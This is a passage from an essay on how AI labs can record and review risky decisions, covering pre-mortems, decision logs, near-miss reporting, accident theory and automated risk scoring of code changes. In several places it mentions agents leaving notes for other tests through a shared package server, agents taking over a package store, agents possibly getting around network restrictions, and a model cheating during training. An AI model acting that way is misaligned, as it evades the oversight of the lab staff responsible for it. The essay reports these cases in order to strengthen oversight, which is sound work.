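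The effect on confidence is better established. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students use one of five methods to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Collins reports that the pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), 53 students considered a university's plan to make everyone change their password after a possible security breach. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined a success or did an unrelated task. The effect was large, at 0.81 standard deviations, but the sample was too small to estimate it precisely.

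Lower confidence is useful only if people were too confident to begin with, and neither experiment could test this because the plans were hypothetical. The drop in confidence may also be temporary. When the students in the 2010 experiment then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group, even though the students had only written down ideas and hadn't fixed the plan.

A pre-mortem can lower people's confidence without changing what they do. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made people less confident, but it also led them to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck, more than their own skill or effort. They did no more to improve their results than people who hadn't imagined failure. The participants were judging their own performance,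 and a team judging a shared plan may behave differently. But an engineer doing a pre-mortem at a lab could easily write "the server had a flaw" and leave out "I asked for more access than I needed".

Only one of these experiments came close to measuring failures. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 officer cadets worked in small teams on six outdoor challenges, planning half with a short pre-mortem and half with their usual method. With the pre-mortem, they made better plans and significantly fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall. This is promising, particularly for short sessions. However, cadets usually discover their mistakes on a challenge course within minutes, while the faults that worry a lab can stay hidden for months. None of this research compared failure rates in real projects with and without pre-mortems.

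### Ten minutes on a package server

In an invented example, an engineer is testing how well agents write software. The test keeps failing because a package is missing, so she wants to give the agents access to the company's package server, which many other tests and training runs also use. She could make the change in a minute.

Instead, she spends ten minutes on it with two colleagues. One runs the server, and the other investigates model misbehaviour and isn't involved in the test. EFCOG recommends inviting such a "wild card", who has broad experience and no direct connection to the project. The engineer takes one minute to explain the change and asks the others to imagine that, three months later, it has caused the company's worst incident of the year. They write down possible reasons for two minutes, read them out for four, and spend the last three deciding what to do.

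| Reason for the imagined failure | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|
| Agents uploaded files that agents in other tests downloaded | Make the access read-only |
| An agent used a flaw in the server to reach the internet | Give the test its own copy of the server, with no internet connection |
| The logs showed the misuse, but nobody read them | Send an alert about unusual requests to a named person |
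| One of the packages contained solutions to the test | Allow only the packages that the test needs |
| The server was overloaded and other teams lost an hour | None: people would notice at once and could fix it |
| An outsider had hidden malicious code in a popular package | None: every test that uses the server already runs this risk |
| The model was too clever to contain | None: it suggests nothing to change about the access |

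The failures in the last three entries could all happen, but they shouldn't affect this decision. The person who runs the server should probably look into malicious packages, but refusing this request would barely reduce that risk. An entry matters to the decision if the change makes the failure more likely and someone can do something about it with reasonable effort.

The engineer ends up with a separate, read-only copy of the server that holds the 40 packages she needs. Setting it up takes an afternoon, and the test runs a day late, but the pre-mortem doesn't stop her plan. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's guess that a pre-mortem generally won't make people abandon a plan they are about to adopt, but will probably lead to improvements everyone recognises.

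The example is also too easy, because after the Hugging Face incident anyone would think of agents passing files through a package server. Before it, a team might have found the first entry in the table far-fetched and never written it down. But security engineers worry about server flaws, the second entry, all the time. A separate copy of the server addresses that worry, and it would also make it much harder for agents in one test to leave notes for agents in another. So a team doesn't have to imagine the exact failure if it chooses a remedy broad enough to cover similar ones.

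Three minutes of writing can bring out what people already half know, as it did with the laptops, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody in the room has. Inviting an outsider helps more with this than extending the session. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) uses Arthur C. Clarke's phrase "failure of imagination" for visions of the future too poor to capture its complexity, and argues that short paths from AI research to products make such failures matter more.

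### One session for each kind of decision

A lab can't hold a pre-mortem for every choice. With 2,000 reviewable decisions a week, as in the earlier worked example, an hour-long session for six people on each would occupy 300 staff full time. The ten-minute version with three people would still occupy 25. Holding the short version only for the 103 decisions that the first screen flagged would take about 52 hours of staff time a week, which is manageable, but the decisions that the screen didn't flag would get no pre-mortem.

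An engineer could do the pre-mortem alone. In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference between individuals and groups, but they measured only confidence and understanding, and an engineer working alone would lack a colleague's knowledge of how the server works. A language model could also list the reasons for failure. Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, compared GPT-4's reasons for a plan's failure with students' reasons, but this was a qualitative case study, and GPT-4 is now very old.

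A more practical option is to hold a full session for each class of decision, such as network access for evaluations, edits to reward code, or how long to keep records. If six people met for an hour twice a year on each of a dozen classes, the sessions would take 144 staff hours a year. The team can then turn the important entries into questions for a screening rule.

| Entry from the session | Screening question |
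|---|---|
| Agents in different tests exchanged files | Can another test or training run read anything this test writes? |
| An agent reached the internet through a permitted server | Can any system that the agents may use connect to the internet? |
| Nobody read the logs | Would misuse go unreported for more than a day? |

If any answer is yes, the change goes to review. A team will never hold a pre-mortem on a setting that an engineer copied without thinking, but she will still have to answer the questions if software attaches them to every change in network access.

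Like any screening rule, the questions miss whatever their writers did not think of. People in a general session also can't consider the details of each change, and their questions go out of date as models gain new abilities. Klein advises rereading the list every few months, which is probably too slow for a lab that releases models every few months, so the lab should also revise the questions after each incident. At Savannah River, the later reviews with topic lists added a quarter of the risks, which suggests using both methods. However, the site's record does not show whether screening questions written this way catch more of the consequential decisions.

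### When the manager has the list

In Klein's procedure, the project manager reviews the list after the session and decides what to change, but is not obliged to act on it. The people in charge of OpenAI's GPT-4o update had already heard testers' doubts when they chose to release it, and hearing similar doubts in a pre-mortem might not have changed their minds. A pre-mortem mainly helps people raise concerns they would otherwise keep to themselves. It does much less about an objection that someone with authority has heard and rejected. A lab could ask whoever approves the change to answer the two or three most serious entries in writing, and could let the person who raised an entry escalate it.

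Participants can misuse the exercise too. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run pre-mortems in the US government, warn that some people may use one to water down a plan or drag it out "in a futile effort to minimize all risk". At a lab, someone who dislikes a project could keep listing possible failures on the whiteboard. The ten-minute limit and the requirement that an entry suggest something to change partly guard against this.

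It is unclear whether frontier labs use pre-mortems for everyday changes. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) recommends them for AI projects and compares them to the wargames that defence and intelligence agencies already run, but it does not document anyone using pre-mortems. A lab that held short pre-mortems might have little reason to publish them.

A lab might also prefer not to write anything down. Miller and Rosenblum worried that the results, or the mere fact of a pre-mortem, could leak to the press or Congress, so they held theirs "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record". An AI company has similar worries, and its list of possible disasters could also turn up in a lawsuit if something does go wrong. People may well speak more freely without notes, but the lab then has no record to turn into screening questions, and if the change fails,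 investigators can't tell whether anyone predicted it.

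## Decision logs and near-miss reports

A decision log records, at the time, what someone decided, why, and what they expected to happen. A pre-mortem without notes loses this information. A useful entry also lists the other options, who owns the decision, and what would reopen it. Meeting minutes usually include the choice, but seldom a prediction that could turn out wrong.

### An entry for a decision to carry on

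In an invented example, agents in a coding evaluation are allowed to download packages from one approved server. At 14:05 a network monitor alerts the on-call engineer that they have also sent 340 requests to an internal documentation server. She investigates for half an hour, lets the run continue and spends five minutes writing this entry.

| Field | Entry, written at 14:40 |
|---|---|
| Choice | Let the evaluation run to its end at 23:00, with the documentation server blocked |
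| Other options | Stop now and rerun tomorrow, which would cost about $6,000; continue without the block |
| Grounds | I read 20 of the 340 requests, picked at random. All fetched manuals for packages the task needs. I have not read the agents' reasoning, and I don't know how they found the server's address |
| Expected result | No more requests to unapproved addresses tonight. I am 90% sure that someone left this server off the approved list by mistake |
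| Owner | H. Brandt, evaluations on call. I told the security engineer on call at 14:35, who did not object |
| Reopen if | The agents contact another unapproved address, upload anything, or appear in another alert. I will check at 17:00 |

The entry is specific enough for a colleague to disagree with. If one request in 20 had been an attempt to do something else, a random sample of 20 would have missed every such attempt 36% of the time. The engineer also estimates a 10% chance that the agents were getting around a restriction. Stopping the run costs $6,000, so it is worthwhile if it would prevent more than $60,000 of harm in that case. A colleague might well tell her to stop the run, or at least to read some of the agents' reasoning before 17:00.

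The last field matters most for decisions to do nothing, because people tend to consider them closed. Suppose OpenAI's on-call staff had written an entry on 27 June, with a condition such as "any sign that agents control shared systems". The takeover of the package store, which responders discovered eight days later, would have reopened the decision to carry on, and the leaders might have read about the message board before restarting the evaluations. That condition is easy to choose in hindsight, but a much broader one, such as any new incident on the same system, would also have worked and required no foresight. A person or a program would still have had to match the new incident to the old entry.

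Over time, staff can also use a log to check their judgement. If they record 50 decisions at 90% confidence, about five should turn out wrong, and if 15 do, the staff are overconfident. Entries that turned out well are just as important, because they show how many similar alerts were harmless.

### Records that software teams and labs already keep

Software teams have a similar format called the architecture decision record, which the programmer Michael Nygard proposed in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). Each record takes a page or two and describes one decision, the circumstances behind it, and all of its expected consequences, including the bad ones. Nygard worried that newcomers who didn't know the reason for a puzzling choice in old code could only accept or change it blindly. The engineer in the earlier example who cut the storage of training transcripts from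 30 days to 7 might have kept it at 30 if a record had explained who needed the older transcripts.

Martin Fowler, another writer on software, recommends in *Architecture Decision Record* (2026) that teams also note how confident they are and which changes in circumstances should make them reconsider. He advises teams never to edit an accepted record, but to write a new one and link the two if they change their minds. This matters for investigations because an entry edited after an accident is no longer evidence of what people thought beforehand.

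Many teams give up on these records. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that Buchgeher and colleagues found over 900 public code repositories with at least one record, but about half of those had fewer than five. They searched for text files with "decision" in the name or contents and checked the results by hand, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026). The count leaves out companies' private code, where habits may be better or worse.

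The format also suits large choices better than small ones. *Lore* (2026) points out that teams use it to explain why they picked one database over another, but not why a particular function handles errors the way it does. Small choices are far more common, people lose the reasons for them most often, and they look more like the consequential decisions at a lab. *Lore* proposes putting the reasons in the message programmers write when they save a change to the shared code, so that the explanation stays with the change.

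Version history, the automatic record of those saved changes, takes no extra effort to keep and shows who altered which line and when. But it doesn't record a decision to leave things as they are, because no lines change. For example, OpenAI's staff may have left no trace in any code when they advised in June that the run could continue.

xAI's published prompts show how far a public version history can help. Outsiders could see when the company added and removed the line about politically incorrect claims, but not who had wanted it or what that person expected it to do. The published prompt also gave them no warning of the outdated instructions that xAI later blamed for Grok's extremist replies.

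Labs also keep some records of how they have broken their own safety frameworks. When Anthropic published the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024, it listed ways it had fallen short of the first. It had finished some evaluations late and had left out common prompting techniques that might have raised a model's scores on a test of dangerous abilities. The policy also set up a way for staff to report suspected breaches anonymously. Anthropic's risk update of April 2026, which disclosed its repeated errors with chains of thought, has a changelog that records a correction made three days after publication. The first version had claimed too much, and the correction made clear that Anthropic had stress-tested only one key component of its training monitor, not the whole system.

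These documents, like OpenAI's public reports of misbehaviour, describe what went wrong but contain much less about what people thought when they made the decision. In the April update, Anthropic repeats an admission about its first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview: "We were not aware of the level of risk that the model posed". Monitoring had shown somewhat similar cheating during training, but staff could not tell how it would carry over to real work. An entry in a decision log should record what staff knew and didn't know, as this account does. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic based the account on notes made at the time or on what people remembered later.

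### Why memory is a poor substitute

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and the classic demonstration is a 1975 paper by Baruch Fischhoff, reprinted in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average chance of 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%.

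Fischhoff told other groups, falsely, that the war had ended differently, and their estimates for the outcome they were given rose in the same way. In all 24 comparisons, across four stories, people gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 11 percentage points. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won put more weight on a remark that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats. An alert about a port sweep probably also seems more important once people know that a break-in followed.

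Asking people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know the result, knowing it still raised their estimates by 9 points. The effect was about the same when they guessed what uninformed students had answered. People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Up to six months later, when the same people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

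Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists one successful replication with 890 participants and two that failed. But the case for hindsight bias doesn't depend on this one design. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) counted more than 800 scholarly papers on the bias, including studies of doctors, auditors and jurors.

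Their review found that people who had watched events unfold remembered correctly how their confidence in the outcome had grown, but placed each step too early. An accident investigator who asks staff in September when they first understood that agents were cooperating could therefore get an honest answer that is weeks too early. Self-interest may push the other way, since staff at a company under scrutiny have reasons to remember knowing less. A dated log entry guards against both errors, and writing it straight away should also help because the bias grows with time.

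An investigator can reduce the bias further by asking how else things could have turned out. In one study, doctors who gave a reason for each possible diagnosis were less affected by knowing the right one, though the effect did not disappear. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of more may conclude that the actual outcome was inevitable.

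#### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is a related error, in which people rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when they know exactly what the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described a 55-year-old man with chest pain to 20 students. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. His doctor decided to operate. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

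That experiment had only twenty students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people and found large effects, about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. The outcome influenced even participants who said it should not count.

This is a serious limit on what a decision log can do. The students had all the relevant information the doctor had, as a reader of a perfect log entry would, and the result still swayed them. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, also treat the two biases as having independent effects on how people judge decisions. A log can correct readers' false beliefs about what staff knew in June, but it won't stop readers from blaming staff for what happened in July.

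A lab could avoid this by having someone grade a sample of entries before anyone knows the results. The grader would check whether the options were complete and whether the evidence supported the stated confidence. This would also catch bad decisions that happened to turn out well, which nobody would otherwise have a reason to investigate. Baron and Hershey concede that results are fair evidence when a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, which is usually the case at a lab without a log.

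### When every step looks reasonable

A log of separate decisions can miss harm that builds up across them. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals between the segments of a booster rocket. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

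The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster because she expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. As she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she instead found in the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and had followed it consistently.

In her 1996 book on the launch, Vaughan describes a cycle that ran for years. Engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which the design did not allow for. They found an explanation and concluded that a second seal provided enough protection. NASA formally accepted the risk, and the next shuttle flew and returned. When the engineers later found slightly worse erosion, they compared it with the level they had already accepted. Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that the managers "continually expanded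 the bounds of acceptable risk". She called this the normalization of deviance.

The same drift could occur at a lab that forbids agents in a test from making requests to unapproved addresses. A team might accept five such requests in one run because they look harmless, then eight in the next because five did no damage, and then twelve. Each increase is small and has a sensible justification.

NASA had documented its decisions thoroughly, and Vaughan worked from those documents. Recording the reasons for every decision therefore did not prevent the drift. To reveal it, an entry would also need to include the original standard and how many exceptions people have already made to it. For example, an entry that reads "twelve requests, four more than last time" omits that the limit was zero and that this is the third exception.

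Another flaw in the argument on the evening before the launch was that the participants considered temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings. Some of those flights had been warm, so the participants saw no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage and found that three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer had damaged O-rings, compared with all four at 63°F or colder. A lab that logs only the alerts that worried somebody would have the same gap in its data.

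Vaughan's account explains why the engineers' objection carried so little weight. Everyone, including the engineers, had already accepted the same problem many times. But the final decision still overruled an objection, so a lab would need a better way to escalate objections like the one raised that evening, as well as a better log of the decisions made in the years before.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and seven more people, after a piece of foam from the fuel tank hit the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that foam had come off the same part of the tank on 10% of the flights for which pictures existed. Vaughan quotes the shuttle programme's manager as saying "We were comfortable with it" a few days after the accident, when he held up a similar piece and doubted that foam was the cause.

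### Near misses can make people bolder

Each flight that returned with a damaged seal was a near miss, but NASA came to treat these flights as evidence that the seals worked. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people generally do this by asking them to rate a manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped some checks under time pressure. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third it escaped failure only by luck. People rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the one who failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

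In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive when a storm might damage it. Everyone received the same data on failures. The Dillon and Tinsley supplement shows that one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to drive. The researchers distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and argue that near misses mainly lower the risk people feel. Surviving storms can be evidence that storms are less dangerous than people feared, but an organisation that always draws that conclusion will take more risk after each near miss until it has a failure.

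How people describe a near miss can change how much risk they take afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Anthropic could describe Claude's false murder tip either way, by emphasising that the police's spam filter worked or that only the filter kept a test from starting a murder investigation. A near-miss form should therefore record what prevented the harm and whether anyone had planned for it to do so.

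### How American aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's.

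The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member fills in a form describing what happened and sends it to NASA. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove everything that could identify the person and return the part of the form that carries the name. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. They also put many of the anonymous reports in a public database.

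The FAA will also generally not impose a fine or suspension on someone who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or people with a recent violation on their record.

People have sent NASA around two million reports, so the system overcomes some of the reluctance to speak up. Its effect on safety is much harder to measure. Fatal airline accidents in the United States became far rarer over the same decades, but airlines also got better engines, collision warnings and crew training. Nobody made a comparison with an aviation system that lacked such reports. The best evidence is individual hazards, such as confusing charts or runway signs, that were corrected after someone reported them. The number of reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose what to send, and the protection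 from fines gives them a reason to report errors that could get them into trouble.

Voluntary reporting can also miss most incidents. The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2012 that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often had not thought of the event as something to report.

A lab could copy parts of this system by sending reports to a group outside the reporter's line of management and promising not to punish honest mistakes. Sharing reports between companies would be harder, because a report detailed enough to warn a competitor might also reveal how a lab trains its models. The TWA crash happened because knowledge of one airline's near miss stayed inside that airline. Labs could repeat each other's failures in the same way, since several give their agents shared package stores and imperfect sandboxes.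 No outside body appears to play NASA's role for frontier labs.

### Perrow's argument that some accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any amount of reporting would be enough to prevent every serious accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have such accidents however carefully people run them, because they combine two features. The first is interactive complexity, which means that a system's parts interact in ways that nobody expects or can quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that each step quickly follows the last, with little slack and no easy way to pause.

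Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel seemed to show the valve was closed, but it meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Operators believed there was too much water in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was minor, and the operators' actions made sense given what they could see. He thought extra safety devices might not help, because each adds parts that can interact, and he recommended abandoning nuclear power.

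The Hugging Face incident fits the first half of his argument well. It grew out of a missing file, and the package store at its centre was part of a safeguard. The second half fits less well, because a reactor keeps producing heat after operators shut it down, while a lab can stop an evaluation and lose only time and money. A lab is tightly coupled mostly because its agents act quickly and can exploit a stolen password before anyone has read the alert.

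The best-known reply came from Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. They studied organisations that seemed to meet Perrow's description but had very few serious accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. Their examples included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor could stop a landing, and in busy periods authority moved from senior officers to whoever knew the task best. Crews trained constantly and talked about small errors. In one often repeated story, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. The crew sent aircraft to land elsewhere until they found the tool, and the next day the commander praised the sailor in front of the others.

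Perrow's theory is difficult to test, because he could explain any safe system as less tightly coupled than it looked, or as lucky so far. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records and described their habits, without checking whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined the control of American nuclear weapons, which also had an excellent record, and found a long list of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder on a fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan concluded that Perrow was closer to the truth, partly because the organisations had reasons to hide such events from others and from themselves.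 The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on both theories and thought neither fully explained the loss of the shuttle.

Labs differ from aircraft carriers in ways that support Perrow's argument. Carrier crews repeat the same operation thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, while labs introduce new models every few months, so nobody has years of experience with any of them. If Perrow is right, a record of past surprises will help little with the next one, and a lab would do better to reduce coupling, for instance by giving each evaluation its own package server and keeping a fast way to stop all evaluations. The Berkeley research gives more reason to spend time on reports. A lab can do both, although they require time from the same engineers.

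### The burden of writing, and who else might read it

If staff wrote a five-minute entry for each of the 2,000 weekly decisions in the earlier example, the log would take 167 hours a week, the equivalent of about four full-time jobs. Writing entries for only the 103 decisions that the first screen flagged would take less than nine hours. That is manageable, but a consequential decision that looked routine would have no entry, and investigators would have to rely on version history and the engineer's answers to the screening questions.

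No study appears to have tested whether decision logs prevent accidents, which makes even the modest effort of keeping them harder to justify. Cognitect could offer only praise from six to ten developers after a few months. The experiments on hindsight show that people misremember, but not that keeping a log reduces accidents. Accidents at a single lab are too rare to settle the question, but wrong decisions to carry on after an alert may be common enough. A lab could ask a random half of its on-call teams to write entries, then compare how quickly the two halves noticed and reversed their mistakes.

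People may also write entries mainly to protect themselves. An entry such as "The team will continue to monitor the situation" can never turn out wrong, so it is useless as a prediction. A stated probability and a specific condition for reopening the decision are harder to fudge. But an engineer whose bonus depends on how her decisions turn out will still be tempted to write 70% when she believes 95%. The FAA's bargain with pilots suggests that keeping the log out of performance reviews would help.

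Lawyers have a more serious objection, which is that entries could be used against the lab in court. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery, and ordinary engineering records have no special protection. If the evaluation in the sample entry had led to a break-in, the victim's lawyer could read "I have not read the agents' reasoning" to a jury. Jurors are as prone to hindsight and outcome bias as anyone else, so they could take a candid and reasonable entry as an admission of fault.

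Companies have reacted to this risk by writing less. General Motors took more than a decade to recall cars with an ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. Anton Valukas, a lawyer the company hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that some employees had taken no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want them to. A company presentation from 2008 advised staff to write "issue" instead of "problem" and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". These practices made it harder for Valukas to establish who had known what, and the company still ended up in court.

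A record can also help the company that keeps it by showing that staff considered the danger and had sensible reasons for their choice. Without one, a lab has to defend itself with chat messages and people's memories, which the other side can attack. Lawmakers can protect candour where it matters enough. A 2005 American law keeps the safety analyses that hospitals send to approved outside organisations out of most lawsuits, but patients can still get their original medical records. A similar rule for AI labs could protect an engineer's written doubts while still letting courts see what the models did.

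## Using AI to flag risky changes and decisions

People write a log entry only when they realise they are making a decision. Software can read every edit to a lab's code and settings, and every transcript of what its agents did, whether or not anyone thought it was important. AI can then pick out the few items a person should look at.

Suppose such a flagger checks the edit that cuts the storage of training transcripts from 30 days to 7. A model takes the edit, the engineer's description of it and the file's history, and scores how likely the change is to cause harm. The lab sets a threshold, such as the score that only the riskiest 5% of changes exceed, and decides what a flag triggers, which could be a warning, a compulsory second review or a block. The flagger could also check a chat in which staff discuss an odd log, or the transcript of a running agent, in which case a flag might page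 an engineer or pause the agent.

A company can train the model on past changes, labelled by whether they caused an incident. This only works for harm that somebody noticed and traced to a change. Missing transcripts don't cause outages, so a model trained on outages probably wouldn't flag this edit. The company could instead give a language model written questions about each change, such as whether it shortens a record. This requires no past incidents, but without them the company can't easily tell how accurate the answers are.

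### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta has trained such a model on its own outages and published unusually detailed results. Its Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a code change, or "diff", is to cause a serious incident. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, describe an older version that used about a dozen measures, such as how many files a change touched and how well its author knew them. They then trained a language model on the text of past changes. It outputs 1 for a predicted incident and 0 otherwise, and the score is based on the probability of each output.

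The researchers tested both versions on past changes. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two changes in a thousand cause an outage. The last column below uses this rate, which happens to match the base rate in the earlier worked example, to estimate how many of the changes flagged by the language model would cause an outage.

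| Share of changes flagged | Incidents caught, older version | Incidents caught, language model | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 26% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 28% | 42% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 85% | 89% | 0.4% |

Flagging 10% of changes at random would catch 10% of incidents, so the language model does about four times better than chance. But the worked example assumed a first screen that caught 80% of consequential decisions while flagging about 5% of all decisions. At that rate, Meta's model catches 26% of incidents. A lab with a screen this accurate would catch about one, instead of three, of its four consequential decisions a week. Meta also has better data than a lab would, because its engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day and people usually notice an outage.

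More recent papers show little sign of a large improvement. Liu and colleagues still cite a catch rate of just over 40% when Meta flags the riskiest 10% of changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) uses 60% as an example of how Meta tunes the score, not as a measured result.

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, 2026) reports much better figures from Amazon Prime Video. The best model caught an average of 83% of risky changes across two datasets, and roughly four in five of its flags were right. One of the datasets is a public collection in which about a quarter of the changes introduced a bug, so a flag was far more likely to be right than at Meta. Kurup also found that the number of lines added or deleted predicted risk poorly and that code complexity predicted it better.

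Lists written by experts did worse than Meta's model at flagging risky changes. Meta used to ask experts which parts of the code were too important to change during periods when an outage would be especially damaging. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) found that these lists would have held back 27% of changes and caught 38% of outages. A statistical version of the risk score would have caught 61% while holding back the same number of changes. A lab that screens changes only by which files they affect may therefore do little better than chance.

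Many important choices at a lab involve settings rather than code, and Meta offers less evidence on these. Meta (2025) acknowledged that configuration changes cause a large share of its incidents, and that its models for predicting such incidents were at an earlier stage than those for code.

### Does a flag change what people do?

Meta's engineers complained that they couldn't act on a risk score alone, so Liu and colleagues highlight the parts of a change that the model weighted most heavily in its score. The two top-ranked blocks of code made up about a quarter of the changed lines and contained the lines that experts blamed for an outage 54% of the time. This narrows the search, but would still point a reviewer to the wrong code in almost half of cases.

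Meta has also run a randomised trial of a stricter process for flagged changes, and such trials are rare in this field. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% to this process. The software assigned an extra reviewer and warned the change's author if they tried to go ahead without resolving the flag. The author could dismiss the warning by giving a reason.

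Under the stricter process, authors abandoned 13% more of their changes, and the number whose final version fell below the risk threshold rose by nearly 10%. Reviewers wrote more comments, and the time from publishing a change to completing it rose by less than half a percent. This is encouraging, mainly because the delay was so small. But the score is only an estimate of risk, and authors had a reason to rework a change until the flag went away, so some may have lowered the score without making the change safer.

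The trial did not report incidents, and it was probably too small to show much about them. If the catch rates in the table applied, about 80 changes in each half would have caused an incident. With so few, the trial could have reliably detected only a reduction of about 40% or more. A lab with fewer changes and rarer failures would find it even harder to show that its flags prevent harm.

The best evidence on outages compares one winter with the previous one. When Meta first used the score to decide which changes could go ahead over the 2023 holidays, it held back only 16% of changes. Mockus and colleagues report that 42% more changes went live than a year earlier, while outages fell by 52%. Other things may have improved during that year, but the result at least suggests that the score did not let through a large number of bad changes.

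### Low scores as permission to skip review

Meta now also uses low risk scores to decide which changes can skip human review. The number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and reviewers could not keep up. Adams and colleagues describe a system that lets a change through without human review if it passes several automatic checks, including the risk score and a language model's review of the code. The system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes, and these caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes.

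That ratio is weaker evidence about the automated reviews than it seems, because the system accepts only changes that already look safe. According to the catch rates in the table, the safer half of changes would cause only about one-eighth as many incidents as the riskier half, whoever reviewed them. The system's other entry requirements reduce the risk further. To measure the effect of skipping human review, Meta would have to assign similar changes at random to a person or to the software.

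The threshold is a small setting that can matter a great deal. Meta relaxed it so that the safest 50% of some changes could qualify, up from 25%. One part of the company effectively turned off the score for changes written by bots and relied on the language model's review. Adams and colleagues saw no rise in incidents after the threshold changed, but they did not run statistical tests, and other rules may have changed at the same time. A lab should review an edit to such a threshold more carefully than the changes the threshold controls.

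### Meta's automated product reviews

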